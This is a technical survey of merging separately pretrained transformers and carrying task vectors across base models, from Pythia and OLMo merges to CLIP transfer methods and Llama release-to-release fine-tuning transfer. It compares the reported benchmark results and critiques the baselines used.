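Matching by weights alone did almost nothing here, although it had removed most of the barrier between small image transformers. Nearly all the improvement came from gradient descent on the loss. Within the heads, the value–output matrices mattered most for language. Leaving them out doubled the barrier for Pythia-160M to 0.37, while leaving out the query–key matrices made no difference.

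For ViT-L, ImageNet accuracy stayed above 69 percent along the whole line between the two models, whereas with plain interpolation it had fallen to 0.1 percent. The original models score 85.8 and 83.0 percent, so the worst point on the line is still more than 13 points below the weaker model.

### Low loss and lost abilities

The barrier for Pythia-1B can be recomputed from perplexities on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The original models have perplexities of 17.69 and 17.64, and their merged midpoint has 22.25. Taking logarithms,

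ln 22.25 − ½(ln 17.69 + ln 17.64) = 3.102 − 2.872 = 0.23

The merged model's perplexity is thus 26 percent higher than the original models' perplexity. Li and Shen describe the barrier for Pythia-160M as "near-zero" and the barriers for the billion-weight models as small. Merging two 1B models gives a model with about the same perplexity as the unmerged Pythia-410M (22.31).

On benchmarks the merged model does much worse than that. SciQ and ARC-Easy contain science questions, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

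| Model | WikiText perplexity | SciQ (%) | ARC-Easy (%) | PIQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, original | about 17.7 | 83.9 | 56.7 | 71.0 |
| Pythia-410M, original | 22.3 | 81.5 | 51.9 | 66.4 |
| Pythia-1B pair, merged after learned matching | 22.3 | 64.4 | 37.2 | 56.4 |
| Pythia-1B pair, plain average | 1,760 | 35.5 | 29.1 | 54.4 |
| Guessing | – | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The merged model keeps about two-thirds of the original's above-chance accuracy on SciQ, 38 percent on ARC-Easy and 31 percent on PIQA. Matching raised PIQA accuracy by only two points over plain averaging, although it cut the perplexity from 1,760 to 22.

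The mismatch probably arises because the transformations were fitted to WikiText. For the Pythia models up to 1.4B, Li and Shen trained the transformations for 50,000 steps, each on 16 passages of 512 tokens, or about 410 million tokens in total. They then measured the barrier on WikiText's test set, which contains separate articles but the same kind of text.

Perplexity along the line supports this explanation. A tenth of the way from either Pythia-1B model toward the other, it falls to about 13, compared with 17.7 for the original models and 23.8 for plain interpolation at one of those points. The transformations cannot change what the endpoints compute, but they can adapt every point between them to WikiText. ViT-L shows no comparable gain. The best point on its line scores 85.89 percent, against 85.82 for the better endpoint, and its endpoints had already been trained on ImageNet, the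 dataset used for matching.

The reported barrier therefore compares a midpoint adapted to WikiText with endpoints that are not. The Pythia-1B midpoint is worse than the best point on the line by ln(22.25/12.99) = 0.54, more than twice the reported barrier. For Pythia-70M, which has the lowest reported barrier (0.06), the midpoint is worse than the best point by 0.48, about eight times the reported barrier. Fine-tuning both endpoints on the same text before measuring the barrier would make the comparison fairer.

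Li and Shen acknowledge that low barriers on WikiText do not yet mean that other abilities survive, and suggest that matching on more text might help. Lower barriers also did not consistently mean better benchmark results. For Pythia-1B, Theus and colleagues' method left a barrier of 0.42 but scored 64.8 percent on SciQ, slightly above the 64.4 percent for the pair with a barrier of 0.23.

### Did the Pythia pairs share a random seed?

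The two models in each Pythia pair come from separate pretraining runs, but they may have begun with the same random weights, which would make them an easier case than networks with different starts. EleutherAI's description of the suite, *Pythia* (2023), explains that the team decided against training the same model with several seeds because a rigorous study with 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) lists seed 1234 for the main Pythia models of every size from 14 million to 12 billion weights. Neither fact establishes which seed was used for the models trained on deduplicated text.

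For the 2.8B models, the weights themselves give stronger evidence. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an account of one researcher's attempt to repeat a Pythia training run, reports a cosine similarity of 0.993 between the weights of the standard and deduplicated models after 1,000 training steps. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) note in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that independent random starts are nearly orthogonal, so their cosine similarity would be close to zero. Some weights, such as normalization scales, start at the same fixed values in every run and raise that baseline, but they could hardly raise it to 0.993, so the two models almost certainly started from the same weights.

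Li and Shen did not test the 2.8B pair. The two models in each pair they did test therefore probably share a seed, but this has not been confirmed. EleutherAI published the models' weights from step 0, so anyone could find out by comparing the starting weights.

Even if the models shared a start, the result would not be trivial, because a shared start usually doesn't prevent a barrier. The Pythia-1B pair had a barrier of 4.60 before matching. The 2.8B models also drifted far apart, to a cosine of 0.43 by the end of training. Tang and colleagues found that even three models with the same starting weights and data order as Pythia-160M ended up about as far from it as models trained with a different data order. These three differed only in a trace of the first gradient that the optimizer had kept.

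But models that begin with the same weights may keep some of their units in matching order, which leaves less for the matching to find. Comparing weights gave almost no benefit, which would fit this explanation, but the evidence is weak because the comparison helped the ViT pairs no more.

*PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of repeated Pythia runs with 14 million to 410 million weights, would allow a stricter test, but only with some of its models. Tang and colleagues found that the 160M versions labeled as having different starting weights had reverted to the original model's weights by step 1. The versions that vary both the starting weights and the data order do have different starts. Until someone repeats the experiment on those, the small transformers of Theus and colleagues are better evidence about different random starts, though they are far smaller than current language models.

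### Why is OLMo harder?

Matching reduced the barrier between the Allen Institute for AI's open language model OLMo-7B and its counterpart, OLMo-7B-Twin-2T, from 8.10 to 1.53. The midpoint still had a perplexity of 51.8, compared with 10.8 and 11.6 for the original models. Size alone cannot explain the remaining barrier, because the barrier for Pythia-6.9B was only 0.18 after the same 20,000 steps of matching. Li and Shen used a lower learning rate for OLMo, so its matching may have been further from finished.

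Differences in training data don't seem to explain it either. *OLMo* (2024) describes 7B runs on two clusters, one with AMD processors and one with NVIDIA. The runs had slightly different batch sizes and performed almost identically by 2 trillion tokens. If the merged pair comes from these runs, as the second model's name suggests, its members had more similar training than those of a Pythia pair. They also trained on about seven times as many tokens as the Pythia models, which gave them more time to diverge.

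The architecture may leave the method less freedom, because many language models encode the position of each word by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on the position. The matrix M then has to give the same result whether it is applied before or after the rotations. In a head with 128 entries, if the encoding rotates 64 pairs at 64 different speeds, this reduces M from 16,384 free numbers to 128. However, removing the query–key matrices did not raise the barrier for Pythia-160M, so this restriction is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

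Different random initializations are a more plausible cause, though nobody has confirmed that the OLMo models had them. Plain averaging gave a perplexity of 558 for the Pythia-6.9B models and about 30,600 for the OLMo models. The second figure is close to guessing at random among some 50,000 tokens. The larger Pythia models seem to have had more in common before any matching, although the 160M pair averaged as badly as the OLMo models.

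A different start would also expose a weakness of the method. It fixes the order of the feed-forward units by comparing weights, and the rotations and head matrices it learns afterward cannot correct a wrong pairing. Li and Shen found that letting the orderings change during learning never altered a pairing, but this may only mean that gradient descent is bad at correcting poor pairings.

A third kind of language model gave a result between those for Pythia and OLMo. Li and Shen merged two 1.8B models with the architecture of Meta's Llama, one trained on the Pile and the other on educational web pages, and the barrier fell from 7.50 to 0.55. Like OLMo, these models have no biases and a newer design than Pythia's. With only one pair of each kind, it is impossible to separate the effects of architecture, data, training length and starting weights.

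### Is this merging without retraining?

This does not extend to large pretrained transformers. The method never changes what either original model computes, so in that sense it trains neither of them. But it produces the merged model by running gradient descent on that model's loss for tens of thousands of steps, which goes well beyond using a few hundred calibration samples to find a correspondence. When Li and Shen used only the training-free step, the barriers stayed about as high as before.

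The training adjusts few parameters and takes fairly little compute. For Pythia-1B, the rotation has about 2.1 million free parameters and the matrices inside the heads have at most 16.8 million, together about 2 percent of the model's size. The training uses 410 million tokens of text, less than 0.2 percent of the amount used to pretrain each model. It took between several hours and a day on one workstation graphics card for the smaller models, and about a day on four cards for the 7B models.

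That budget is also large enough for an ordinary round of LoRA fine-tuning. A useful control would therefore fine-tune one of the original models on WikiText with the same number of steps and trainable weights, then compare it with the merged model on WikiText and the benchmarks. The original would start with a large advantage, since the merged Pythia-1B model scores lower on all three benchmarks than an unmodified model with less than half as many weights.

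## Can a task vector be moved to a separately pretrained model?

Merging two separately pretrained transformers took tens of thousands of gradient descent steps because the merged model had to combine everything both had learned. Moving a task vector is a smaller job because the target model keeps its own weights. Only the change that fine-tuning made to the source model has to be translated, and even a rough translation might help.

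Son and colleagues compared four methods on one pair of CLIP image classifiers. Both models use the ViT-B/16 architecture, but the source was pretrained on DataComp-XL and the target on LAION-2B, two large collections of captioned web images. The team fine-tuned the source separately on eight tasks and moved each task vector to the target without training the target. The table gives the target's accuracy in percent. GradFix, Theseus and BiCo used five labeled calibration samples per class, and TransFusion used none.

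| Task | Untouched | Direct addition | TransFusion | GradFix | Theseus | BiCo | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 50.2 | 36.1 | 50.3 | 65.3 | 56.6 | 78.3 | 94.7 |
| Traffic signs | 48.4 | 34.0 | 49.5 | 63.8 | 58.5 | 82.0 | 99.0 |
| House numbers | 50.1 | 20.3 | 52.6 | 65.1 | 60.7 | 72.7 | 97.9 |
| Aerial scenes | 68.2 | 63.2 | 68.3 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 85.7 | 96.8 |
| Textures | 56.0 | 54.7 | 56.7 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 68.5 | 83.5 |
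| Car models | 88.6 | 86.8 | 88.6 | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.7 | 92.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 65.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 92.2 | 99.7 |
| Everyday scenes | 70.4 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 73.1 | 79.4 |
| Mean | 62.2 | 54.2 | 63.7 | 70.8 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 92.9 |

Direct addition lowers the target's score by eight points on average. BiCo achieves 58 percent of the gain from fine-tuning, GradFix 28 percent, Theseus 22 percent and TransFusion 5 percent. When classifying car models, where fine-tuning would add little, all three methods that use calibration samples leave the target slightly worse than before. Five samples per class can also add up to many images, since the total is 50 for the digits but 1,985 for the everyday scenes, which have 397 classes.

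### Reordering heads and units

TransFusion, from Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, adapts weight matching to transformers. Ordinary weight matching would treat an attention layer as one long list of units and could scatter the units of one head across several others, which changes what the layer computes. TransFusion keeps the heads whole:

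1. Compute the singular values of each head's query, key and value weights in both base models.
2. Pair the heads so that the total distance between their singular values is as small as possible.
3. Within each pair, reorder the source head's units to maximize the dot product of the two heads' weights.
4. Match the units of the feed-forward layers by their weights in the usual way.
5. Apply all these reorderings to the task vector, and add it to the target.

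Step 2 uses singular values because they stay the same when a matrix's rows or columns are reordered. TransFusion can therefore compare two heads before it knows how their units correspond. But singular values measure only the strengths of a head's directions, so two heads that respond to quite different things can have the same singular values. Pairing heads by singular values still did better than the alternatives in the original experiments. On satellite images, the transported task vector gained 4.95 points with this pairing, 2.22 with the heads in their original order, and 1.32 with heads paired by comparing their weights directly.

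Another problem is that adding a layer's output to the residual stream mixes unrelated signals if the two have their dimensions in different orders. TransFusion solves this for the source model by inserting a reordering into the path that carries the stream past the layer. The target model has no such step, so parts of the task vector may still affect the wrong dimensions of its stream.

The original tests moved task vectors from a model pretrained on CommonPool, another web collection, to one pretrained on DataComp. TransFusion gained 0.2 to 5 points on four tasks, while direct addition lost 0.2 to 22 points. TransFusion needs no data, and one matching can be reused for every task vector from the same source. The small gains are consistent with the earlier results on merging image transformers, where reordering left a barrier that only rotations removed.

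### Keeping the entries that the target's gradient supports

GradFix makes no attempt to find out which units correspond. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, leave every entry of the task vector in its place and discard those that seem likely to harm the target:

1. For each labeled sample, compute the gradient of the target's loss with respect to every weight.
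2. At each weight, take a majority vote of the samples on whether raising or lowering the weight would reduce the loss.
3. Keep the entries of the task vector that have the winning sign, and set the others to zero.
4. Multiply the result by a coefficient α and add it to the target.

Suppose that the task vector is (0.5, −0.2, 0.3) and the target's gradient is (−1, −2, 0.5). To first order, adding α times the whole task vector changes the loss by α(−0.5 + 0.4 + 0.15) = 0.05α, a slight increase. The gradient favors raising the first two weights and lowering the third, so only the first entry survives. The change in the loss is then −0.5α. In general, for the gradient g and the set K of surviving entries, the first-order change is

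−α Σ |gᵢ||τᵢ|, summed over i in K

which can never be positive. This guarantee holds only for small α and a correct estimate of the gradient's signs. It also holds for any vector whatever, since masking makes even random numbers point downhill.

To check that the task vector matters, the team applied the same mask to random numbers with the task vector's overall mean and spread. Averaged over five of the eight tasks, with five samples per class, accuracy rose from 54.4 percent to only 55.3 percent with the random vector, but to 67.6 percent with the real one. The real task vector therefore contributes something, but it may not be knowledge of the task, because the random numbers also lacked the real vector's pattern of large changes in some layers and small ones in others. Shuffling the task vector's entries within each layer would be a stricter control.

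The GradFix paper also describes an ideal version that takes the signs from the target's own task vector instead of from a few gradients. This version reached 85.7 percent on the five tasks when it dropped the entries whose signs disagreed. When it instead gave every entry the ideal sign, it reached 92.9 percent, close to the fine-tuned target's 94.7 percent. The paper takes this as evidence that the source's task vector can transfer well once its signs are right. But those signs come from a target that has already learned the task, and they give the direction of change for every weight. When every entry gets the ideal sign, the source contributes only the sizes of the changes.

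### Similar features in different coordinates

Reordering assumes that each unit in the source has a counterpart in the target, while GradFix doesn't match units. Theseus and BiCo match directions, each of which may involve many units. Son and colleagues justify matching directions by using two measures to compare the inputs that each layer receives in the two base models.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is high when both networks represent the same pairs of images as similar or different. The cosine between the two networks' vectors for the same image depends instead on whether matching entries agree. Suppose that the source represents two images as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The target's vectors are the source's vectors rotated by 90 degrees. The rotation preserves the vectors' lengths and the angle between them, so CKA is 1, its maximum. But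 each image's vector in the target is at right angles to its vector in the source, so the cosine is zero.

The two CLIP models look much like this, with high CKA throughout the network but extremely low cosine similarity. They appear to have learned similar features but to store them along different directions. Adding a task vector directly can therefore fail even between models that work alike, because the directions it responds to mean something else in the target. However, CKA gives the most weight to the strongest directions, so the models could still differ in the weaker ones.

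If one representation is roughly a rotated copy of the other, a standard calculation called orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation. Let x_A and x_B be the two models' vectors for the same input. The aim is to find the orthogonal matrix R that minimizes the sum of ‖R x_A − x_B‖² over the calibration samples. If the singular value decomposition of Σ x_B x_Aᵀ is UDVᵀ, the answer is

R = UVᵀ

Computing the rotation requires no search or training. It needs few images because each supplies many vectors. ViT-B/16 normally cuts an image into 196 patches, so ten images give about 2,000 vectors per layer. After the rotation, the cosine between the two CLIP models rose substantially.

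Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, built Theseus on this calculation. For each layer it works as follows:

1. Run the calibration samples through both base models, and record the layer's inputs and outputs.
2. Find the rotation R_in that best carries the source's inputs to the target's, and the rotation R_out that does the same for the outputs.
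3. Translate the layer's task vector with τ_B = R_out τ_A R_inᵀ.
4. Multiply it by a coefficient and add it to the target.

The matrices in the formula act from right to left. R_inᵀ converts the target's input into the source's coordinates, τ_A computes the change that fine-tuning made there, and R_out converts this change into the target's coordinates. Rotations do not change lengths, so the translated task vector is as large as the original. Steps 1 to 3 need images but no labels.

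These rotations are mostly not function-preserving symmetries, because rotating a feed-forward layer's hidden units would change what the model computes. This is not a problem for Theseus, because it applies the rotations only to the task vector and leaves the target's own weights as they are.

### Matching inputs by activations and outputs by gradients

BiCo, the method of Son and colleagues, uses the same formula but finds R_out differently. It starts from the outer-product form of a layer's task vector:

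τ_A = −Σ ηₜ gₜ xₜᵀ

As before, xₜ is the layer's input at step t, gₜ the gradient at its output and ηₜ the learning rate. Suppose that the target could repeat the same steps in its own coordinates. Its inputs would be R_in xₜ and its gradients R_out gₜ, so its task vector would be

τ_B = −Σ ηₜ (R_out gₜ)(R_in xₜ)ᵀ = R_out (−Σ ηₜ gₜ xₜᵀ) R_inᵀ = R_out τ_A R_inᵀ

The derivation shows that R_out must translate gradients. BiCo therefore runs the labeled samples forward and backward through both base models once. It then fits R_in to the layer inputs and R_out to the gradients at the layer outputs, whereas Theseus fits R_out to the outputs.

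If the target's outputs were an exact rotation of the source's, y_B = R y_A, the chain rule would give g_B = R g_A, so fitting to outputs and fitting to gradients would give the same R. Real models match only approximately, and each fit is best in the directions where its data are largest. Fitting to outputs therefore favors directions with strong signals, while fitting to gradients favors directions in which the loss is sensitive, which are the ones that fine-tuning changes.

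BiCo relies on some approximations. The gradients from the source's fine-tuning no longer exist, so it uses gradients from the base model before fine-tuning. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but Son and colleagues fine-tuned with AdamW, which rescales each gradient entry. Layer inputs also change during fine-tuning. In most layers, one minus the cosine similarity between the old and new inputs stayed below 0.4. Son and colleagues consider this consistent, but it allows the inputs to rotate by up to 53 degrees.

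A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows why both the input and output sides matter. The earlier one-step task vector, with x = (1, 2), g = (3, −1) and η = 0.1, changes the source's output for x by (−1.5, 0.5). Suppose the target represents the same input rotated by 90 degrees, as (−2, 1), and stores the two outputs in the opposite order. The correct change in the target is then (0.5, −1.5).

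| Part of the task vector translated | Change in the target's output |
|---|---|
| Neither side | (0, 0) |
| Input side only | (−1.5, 0.5) |
| Output side only | (0, 0) |
| Both sides | (0.5, −1.5) |

The task vector responds to this input only if the input side is included, but with the input side alone, it responds at full strength and changes the wrong outputs.

Son and colleagues tested the same variants on the two CLIP models. The table shows the mean percentage accuracy over the eight tasks for different total numbers of calibration samples per task. The unmodified target model scores 62.2%.

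| Method | 10 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input side only, by activations | 61.0 | 61.1 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| Output side only, by gradients | 64.8 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 70.5 |
| Both sides by gradients | 62.3 | 63.1 | 64.5 | 65.6 |
| Theseus (both sides by activations) | 65.8 | 67.4 | 68.5 | 69.0 |
| BiCo | 67.5 | 73.1 | 76.4 | 79.7 |

Translating only the input side avoids most of the damage caused by adding the task vector directly, but the target model still does slightly worse than it does unmodified, and more samples do not help. Using gradients on both sides works poorly, so BiCo's advantage does not come simply from using gradients. BiCo does almost as well with 100 images per task as with five per class, which can mean up to 1,985 images per task.

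Why the output side works alone is harder to explain, since it doesn't help in the small example. R_out may contain information about the task as well as about the two coordinate systems, because BiCo fits it to the target's gradients on labeled images of that task, and those gradients show which changes would reduce the loss. Running a random vector through BiCo's two rotations would help separate these effects. Rinaldi and colleagues ran a similar test with Theseus, for a wider target model, and the random vector gained less than half a point.

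### Would fine-tuning on the same samples do better?

Anyone with five labeled images per class could also fine-tune the target model on them. The eight-task comparison doesn't include this baseline, so we can't tell from it whether BiCo or GradFix makes good use of the labels.

In other experiments, both teams compared their methods with fine-tuning, but only for a single training step, to match the amount of computation their methods use. With five samples per class and a wider CLIP model as the target, Son and colleagues measured an accuracy of 57.7 percent for the unmodified target, 67.2 after one step of fine-tuning, 61.7 with Theseus and 78.5 with BiCo. On five tasks with ViT-B/16, the GradFix paper reports 65.0 percent for one step and 67.6 for GradFix. With the larger ViT-L/14, one step did slightly better than GradFix at 20 samples per class (74.3 against 74.2) and a full point better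 at 50.

A single fine-tuning step is a weak baseline for GradFix. The first step of AdamW moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. The GradFix experiments used a learning rate of 0.00001, and the paper does not report tuning it, whereas GradFix's coefficient was chosen on validation images. Someone with labeled images would also normally take more than one step. A few hundred steps on so little data would still take little compute, although the model might overfit.

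Few-shot orthogonal matching is the only method here that its developers compared with longer training. In *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025) moved task vectors between two ViT-B/32 models, one pretrained on YFCC100M and the other on LAION-400M. They used one rotation U per layer and task to change each task vector τ into UᵀτU. Starting from the identity matrix, they adjusted U by gradient descent to lower the target model's loss, with a penalty to keep it close to orthogonal, rather than calculating it from activations. They trained on 100 labeled images per task, which they expanded to 1,000 by flipping, blurring or removing color.

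Adding the task vectors for all eight tasks to one target model changed its mean accuracy from 51.8 percent to 51.5 without rotation and to 71.9 with the learned rotations. Fine-tuning one model on the same images for all eight tasks gave a similar mean of 72.9 percent. Fine-tuning did better on traffic signs (76.5 against 65.0) and house numbers (79.2 against 70.8), but it lowered accuracy on car models from 74.5 to 63.3, while the rotated task vectors left it unchanged. The rotated task vectors also let a user add or remove each task separately.

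It is also unclear how much the source's task vectors contributed. In this architecture, each U is a 768-by-768 matrix, with as many adjustable entries as the weight matrix it modifies. The penalty restricts those entries but still leaves them a lot of freedom, so the method may be largely another way of fine-tuning the target. A control with random task vectors would show whether it is.

The GradFix and BiCo results are evidence that a task vector can help a separately pretrained model, but without a proper baseline, they don't show that moving one saves labeled data. TransFusion and Theseus are more clearly useful because they can work when nobody has labels for the task and fine-tuning is impossible. In the eight-task comparison, TransFusion gained 1.6 points and Theseus gained 6.7.

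When training data is plentiful, a transferred task vector can speed up early fine-tuning. Rinaldi and colleagues fine-tuned target models with and without a task vector from Theseus. A model with the vector performed as well after 50 steps as one without it did after 150, but the two later reached similar results. The saving of about 100 steps is modest compared with the 2,000 steps usually used for these tasks.

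### How much the scores depend on the setup

The Theseus paper reports results for the same pair of CLIP models, again with five samples per class, but its ranking differs. Theseus scores 73.7 percent and GradFix 73.3 percent. Direct addition does not hurt the target model, which scores 60.6 percent with it and 60.3 percent without it.

Much of the difference probably comes from the coefficient α. Rinaldi and colleagues chose it on labeled validation images, and a small enough α makes any task vector harmless. Son and colleagues added BiCo's task vectors at full strength. GradFix's accuracy depends heavily on α. In a test in the Theseus paper, GradFix scored 54.5 percent at α = 1 and 36.1 percent at α = 2, while Theseus scored 71.2 and 73.3 percent. So the 70.8 percent that Son and colleagues report for GradFix presumably required a smaller α. Choosing α on validation data also means that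 a method uses more labels than its five samples per class.

Some baseline figures in the Theseus paper look misplaced as well. The paper lists the unmodified target model at 84.5 percent on car models, 57.1 on handwritten digits and 68.7 on everyday scenes. These figures match, to one decimal place, the scores it reports for a different, wider model. Son and colleagues measured 88.6, 65.8 and 70.4 for the target model. With their figures for those three tasks, the gain from Theseus at five samples per class falls from 13.4 points to 11.6.

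### Models of different widths

Theseus and BiCo also work when the two models have layers of different widths, where the task vector can't be added directly. The matrix R is then rectangular. If the target model is wider, R maps the source's directions into the target's larger space without distorting them. If the target is narrower, R drops some of those directions.

Son and colleagues tested task vector transfer in both directions between ViT-B/16 and the wider ViT-B/16-plus, using 100 calibration samples per task. The crude alternative is to pad the task vector with zeros or truncate it to fit.

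| Direction | Untouched | Padded or cut | Theseus | BiCo | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow to wide | 57.7 | 53.8 | 61.5 | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| Wide to narrow | 62.2 | 44.7 | 68.7 | 81.4 | 92.9 |

The choice of samples matters more when there are few of them. With ten images, a BiCo transfer from wide to narrow cut accuracy on satellite images from 50.2 to 20.4 percent. With 100 images, a transfer from narrow to wide scored 76.5 percent when the images were chosen at random, 70.3 when they came from only half of the classes, and 66.0 when they came from one class. Even images from one class were enough to beat the unmodified target model, so much of the correspondence between the models does not depend on the particular class.

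When the models also differ in depth, the results vary more between teams. Son and colleagues moved task vectors from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, which has twice as many layers, by reusing source layers. BiCo reached 83.2 percent. They report 70.3 percent for the untouched target, but their eight scores for it average 73.0. The gain is therefore 10.2 points, not the reported 12.9. In *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) repeated the transfer with ten batches of calibration samples. They found a gain of only 3.2 points for BiCo, from 73.9 to 77.1 percent, and 1.7 points for Theseus. Their earlier paper had reported a gain of 6.6 points for Theseus on the same kind of transfer.

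Their new method, ARIADNE, reached 84.5 percent in the same test without moving any weights. It computes a new task vector for the target from scratch, first recording how fine-tuning shifted the source's residual stream after each block of layers and rotating that shift into the target's coordinates. It then uses regression to find the change to one weight matrix in the matching target block that would best reproduce the shift. This needs no labels. A version that fits the rotations to gradients from labeled samples reached 86.5 percent. With random rotations instead of fitted ones, the target returned to 73.9 percent, so the correspondence between the two models is essential here too.

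## Can fine-tuning be carried over to a newer version of the same base model?

Separately pretrained models store similar features along different directions, so a task vector is of little use in the other model until someone translates it. A base model that its developers have simply trained further should be easier, because its units started in their old places. Let θ₀ be the old base, θ₁ the new one and θ₀* the old fine-tuned model. The procedure is then a single line:

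θ_new = θ₁ + (θ₀* − θ₀)

Adding the task vector to the new base requires no matching or calibration samples, and users often skip the scaling coefficient too. If c = θ₁ − θ₀ is the change from the extra pretraining and τ is the task vector, the result is θ₀ + c + τ. This is ordinary task arithmetic on the old base, with c as one of the two vectors, so c and τ can interfere like any other pair.

### Adding conversation to a model that has learned another language

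Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, trained Llama 2 13B on a further 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They then added the "chat vector", the difference between the weights of Meta's Llama 2-chat and Llama 2, to the resulting model. They also added it to Chinese and Korean models that others had trained. GPT-4 gave each answer to 80 translated questions a score out of 10.

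| New base | Fine-tuned directly | Chat vector added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese Llama 2 13B | 6.13 | 7.03 | 7.37 |
| Chinese-LLaMA 13B | 7.58 | 7.07 | 7.86 |
| Korean Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 6.08 | – |
| Breeze 7B (Mistral trained further in Chinese) | 7.34 | 7.77 | – |

The chat vector does better in three of the four cases, but it includes the effects of all of Meta's post-training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. The direct fine-tuning in the first row used only about 80,000 examples written by GPT-4. Huang and colleagues couldn't get Meta's data, so they couldn't compare the two methods on equal terms. Breeze also has a different vocabulary size, so they left out the embedding and output layers and added the rest of the chat vector at half strength.

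The main failure was that some models went back to answering in English. With the chat vector, Chinese-LLaMA answered only 65 percent of the questions in Chinese. Halving the vector raised this to 100 percent but cut the score from 7.07 to 4.61. The vector evidently contains both the ability to follow instructions and a tendency to reply in English, and a single coefficient can't separate them. Fine-tuning the model in Chinese before adding half the vector solved the problem, giving 100 percent Chinese answers and a score of 7.89.

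Another option is to train the chat model on the new text. Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024), using Llama 3 8B and up to a billion tokens of recent news. Training the instruction-tuned model on the full billion lowered its average score from 62.9 to 58.0, while training the base model and then adding the task vector gave 63.1. However, the transferred model lost some of its ability to format answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 73.2 percent under lenient marking but only 49.5 percent when the answer had to appear in the prescribed form. The original instruct model scored about 75 percent either way.

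### From one Llama release to the next

*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) transferred instruction tuning between Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B in both directions. MATH tests competition mathematics, GPQA tests graduate-level science, MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Base | Fine-tuning | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
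|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | none | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| 3.1 | 3.0, transferred | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| 3.0 | 3.1, transferred | 82.8 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| 3.1 | 3.1 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

Llama 3.1 with the old fine-tuning performs far better than the bare base model, but apart from IFEval, its scores (third row) are nearly the same as the old instruct model's (second row). The fourth row shows that the large improvement in mathematics between the releases came mostly from better fine-tuning. This is consistent with the formula, because θ₁ + τ is also θ₀* + c, the old fine-tuned model with some extra pretraining added.

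The best-known result in the area comes from *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study that transferred fine-tuning from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. It reports that the 70B model reached about 95 percent of the official Llama 3.1 instruct model's performance. Averaged over the study's 12 benchmarks, the transferred model scores 75.9 and the official one 80.1, but the old Llama 3 instruct model already scores 76.2. At 8B, the transferred model averages 59.9, compared with 58.9 for the old instruct model and 66.3 for the new one. Its largest shortfalls against the new model are on MATH (28.9 against 49.7) and on API-Bank, a test of tool use (51.9 against 82.1).

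Cao, Wu and colleagues also predict the transferred model's score by adding the gain that fine-tuning gave the old base to the new base's score. This formula explains over 99 percent of the variation across more than 500 measurements, but benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that many crude predictors would also explain most of it. On the eleven 70B benchmarks with all the necessary scores, the formula's average error is 5.8 points, compared with 1.2 points for assuming that the transferred model will score the same as the old instruct model.

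The case for transfer is stronger when the fine-tuning is specialized and nobody has repeated it on the new base. The ParamΔ team moved a medical model's task vector from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B. The model's average on six medical tests fell from 93.0 to 89.8, still far above the general Llama 3 instruct model's 77.5, and its IFEval score rose from 52.3 to 75.4. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct in three languages and added the resulting weight differences to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Turkish scores rose from 27.7 to 43.2 percent and Malagasy scores from 27.6 to 32.3. Sinhala scores fell from 33.0 to 32.3 because Llama 3.1 was already better in that language than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. Lin and colleagues did not fine-tune Llama 3.1 on these languages, so it is unknown how transfer compares with fine-tuning the new model directly.

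Cao, Wu and colleagues also tested base models with new knowledge, but on a very small scale. They trained Llama 3.1 models for 60 to 125 steps on an invented biography and then transferred instruction tuning to them. The models answered 76.7 percent of questions about the biography, up from zero. The 8B model lost 11 points on a test of function calling and nine on the coding benchmark HumanEval. Such a short run is very unlikely to have reorganized the network, so the narrow training text is a more likely cause of these losses than the transfer.

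### How far the base can move

Successive releases allow only a few comparisons, and their developers don't always document how the weights are related. Lin and colleagues therefore used five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B. M1, M2 and M3 come from the first stage, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. M4 and M5 come from a second stage on better and more technical data, after 6,000 and 12,000 further steps. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each resulting task vector to every other checkpoint. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

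| Target | Untouched | From M1 | From M2 | From M3 | From M4 | From M5 | Fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 13.2 | – | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 45.1 |
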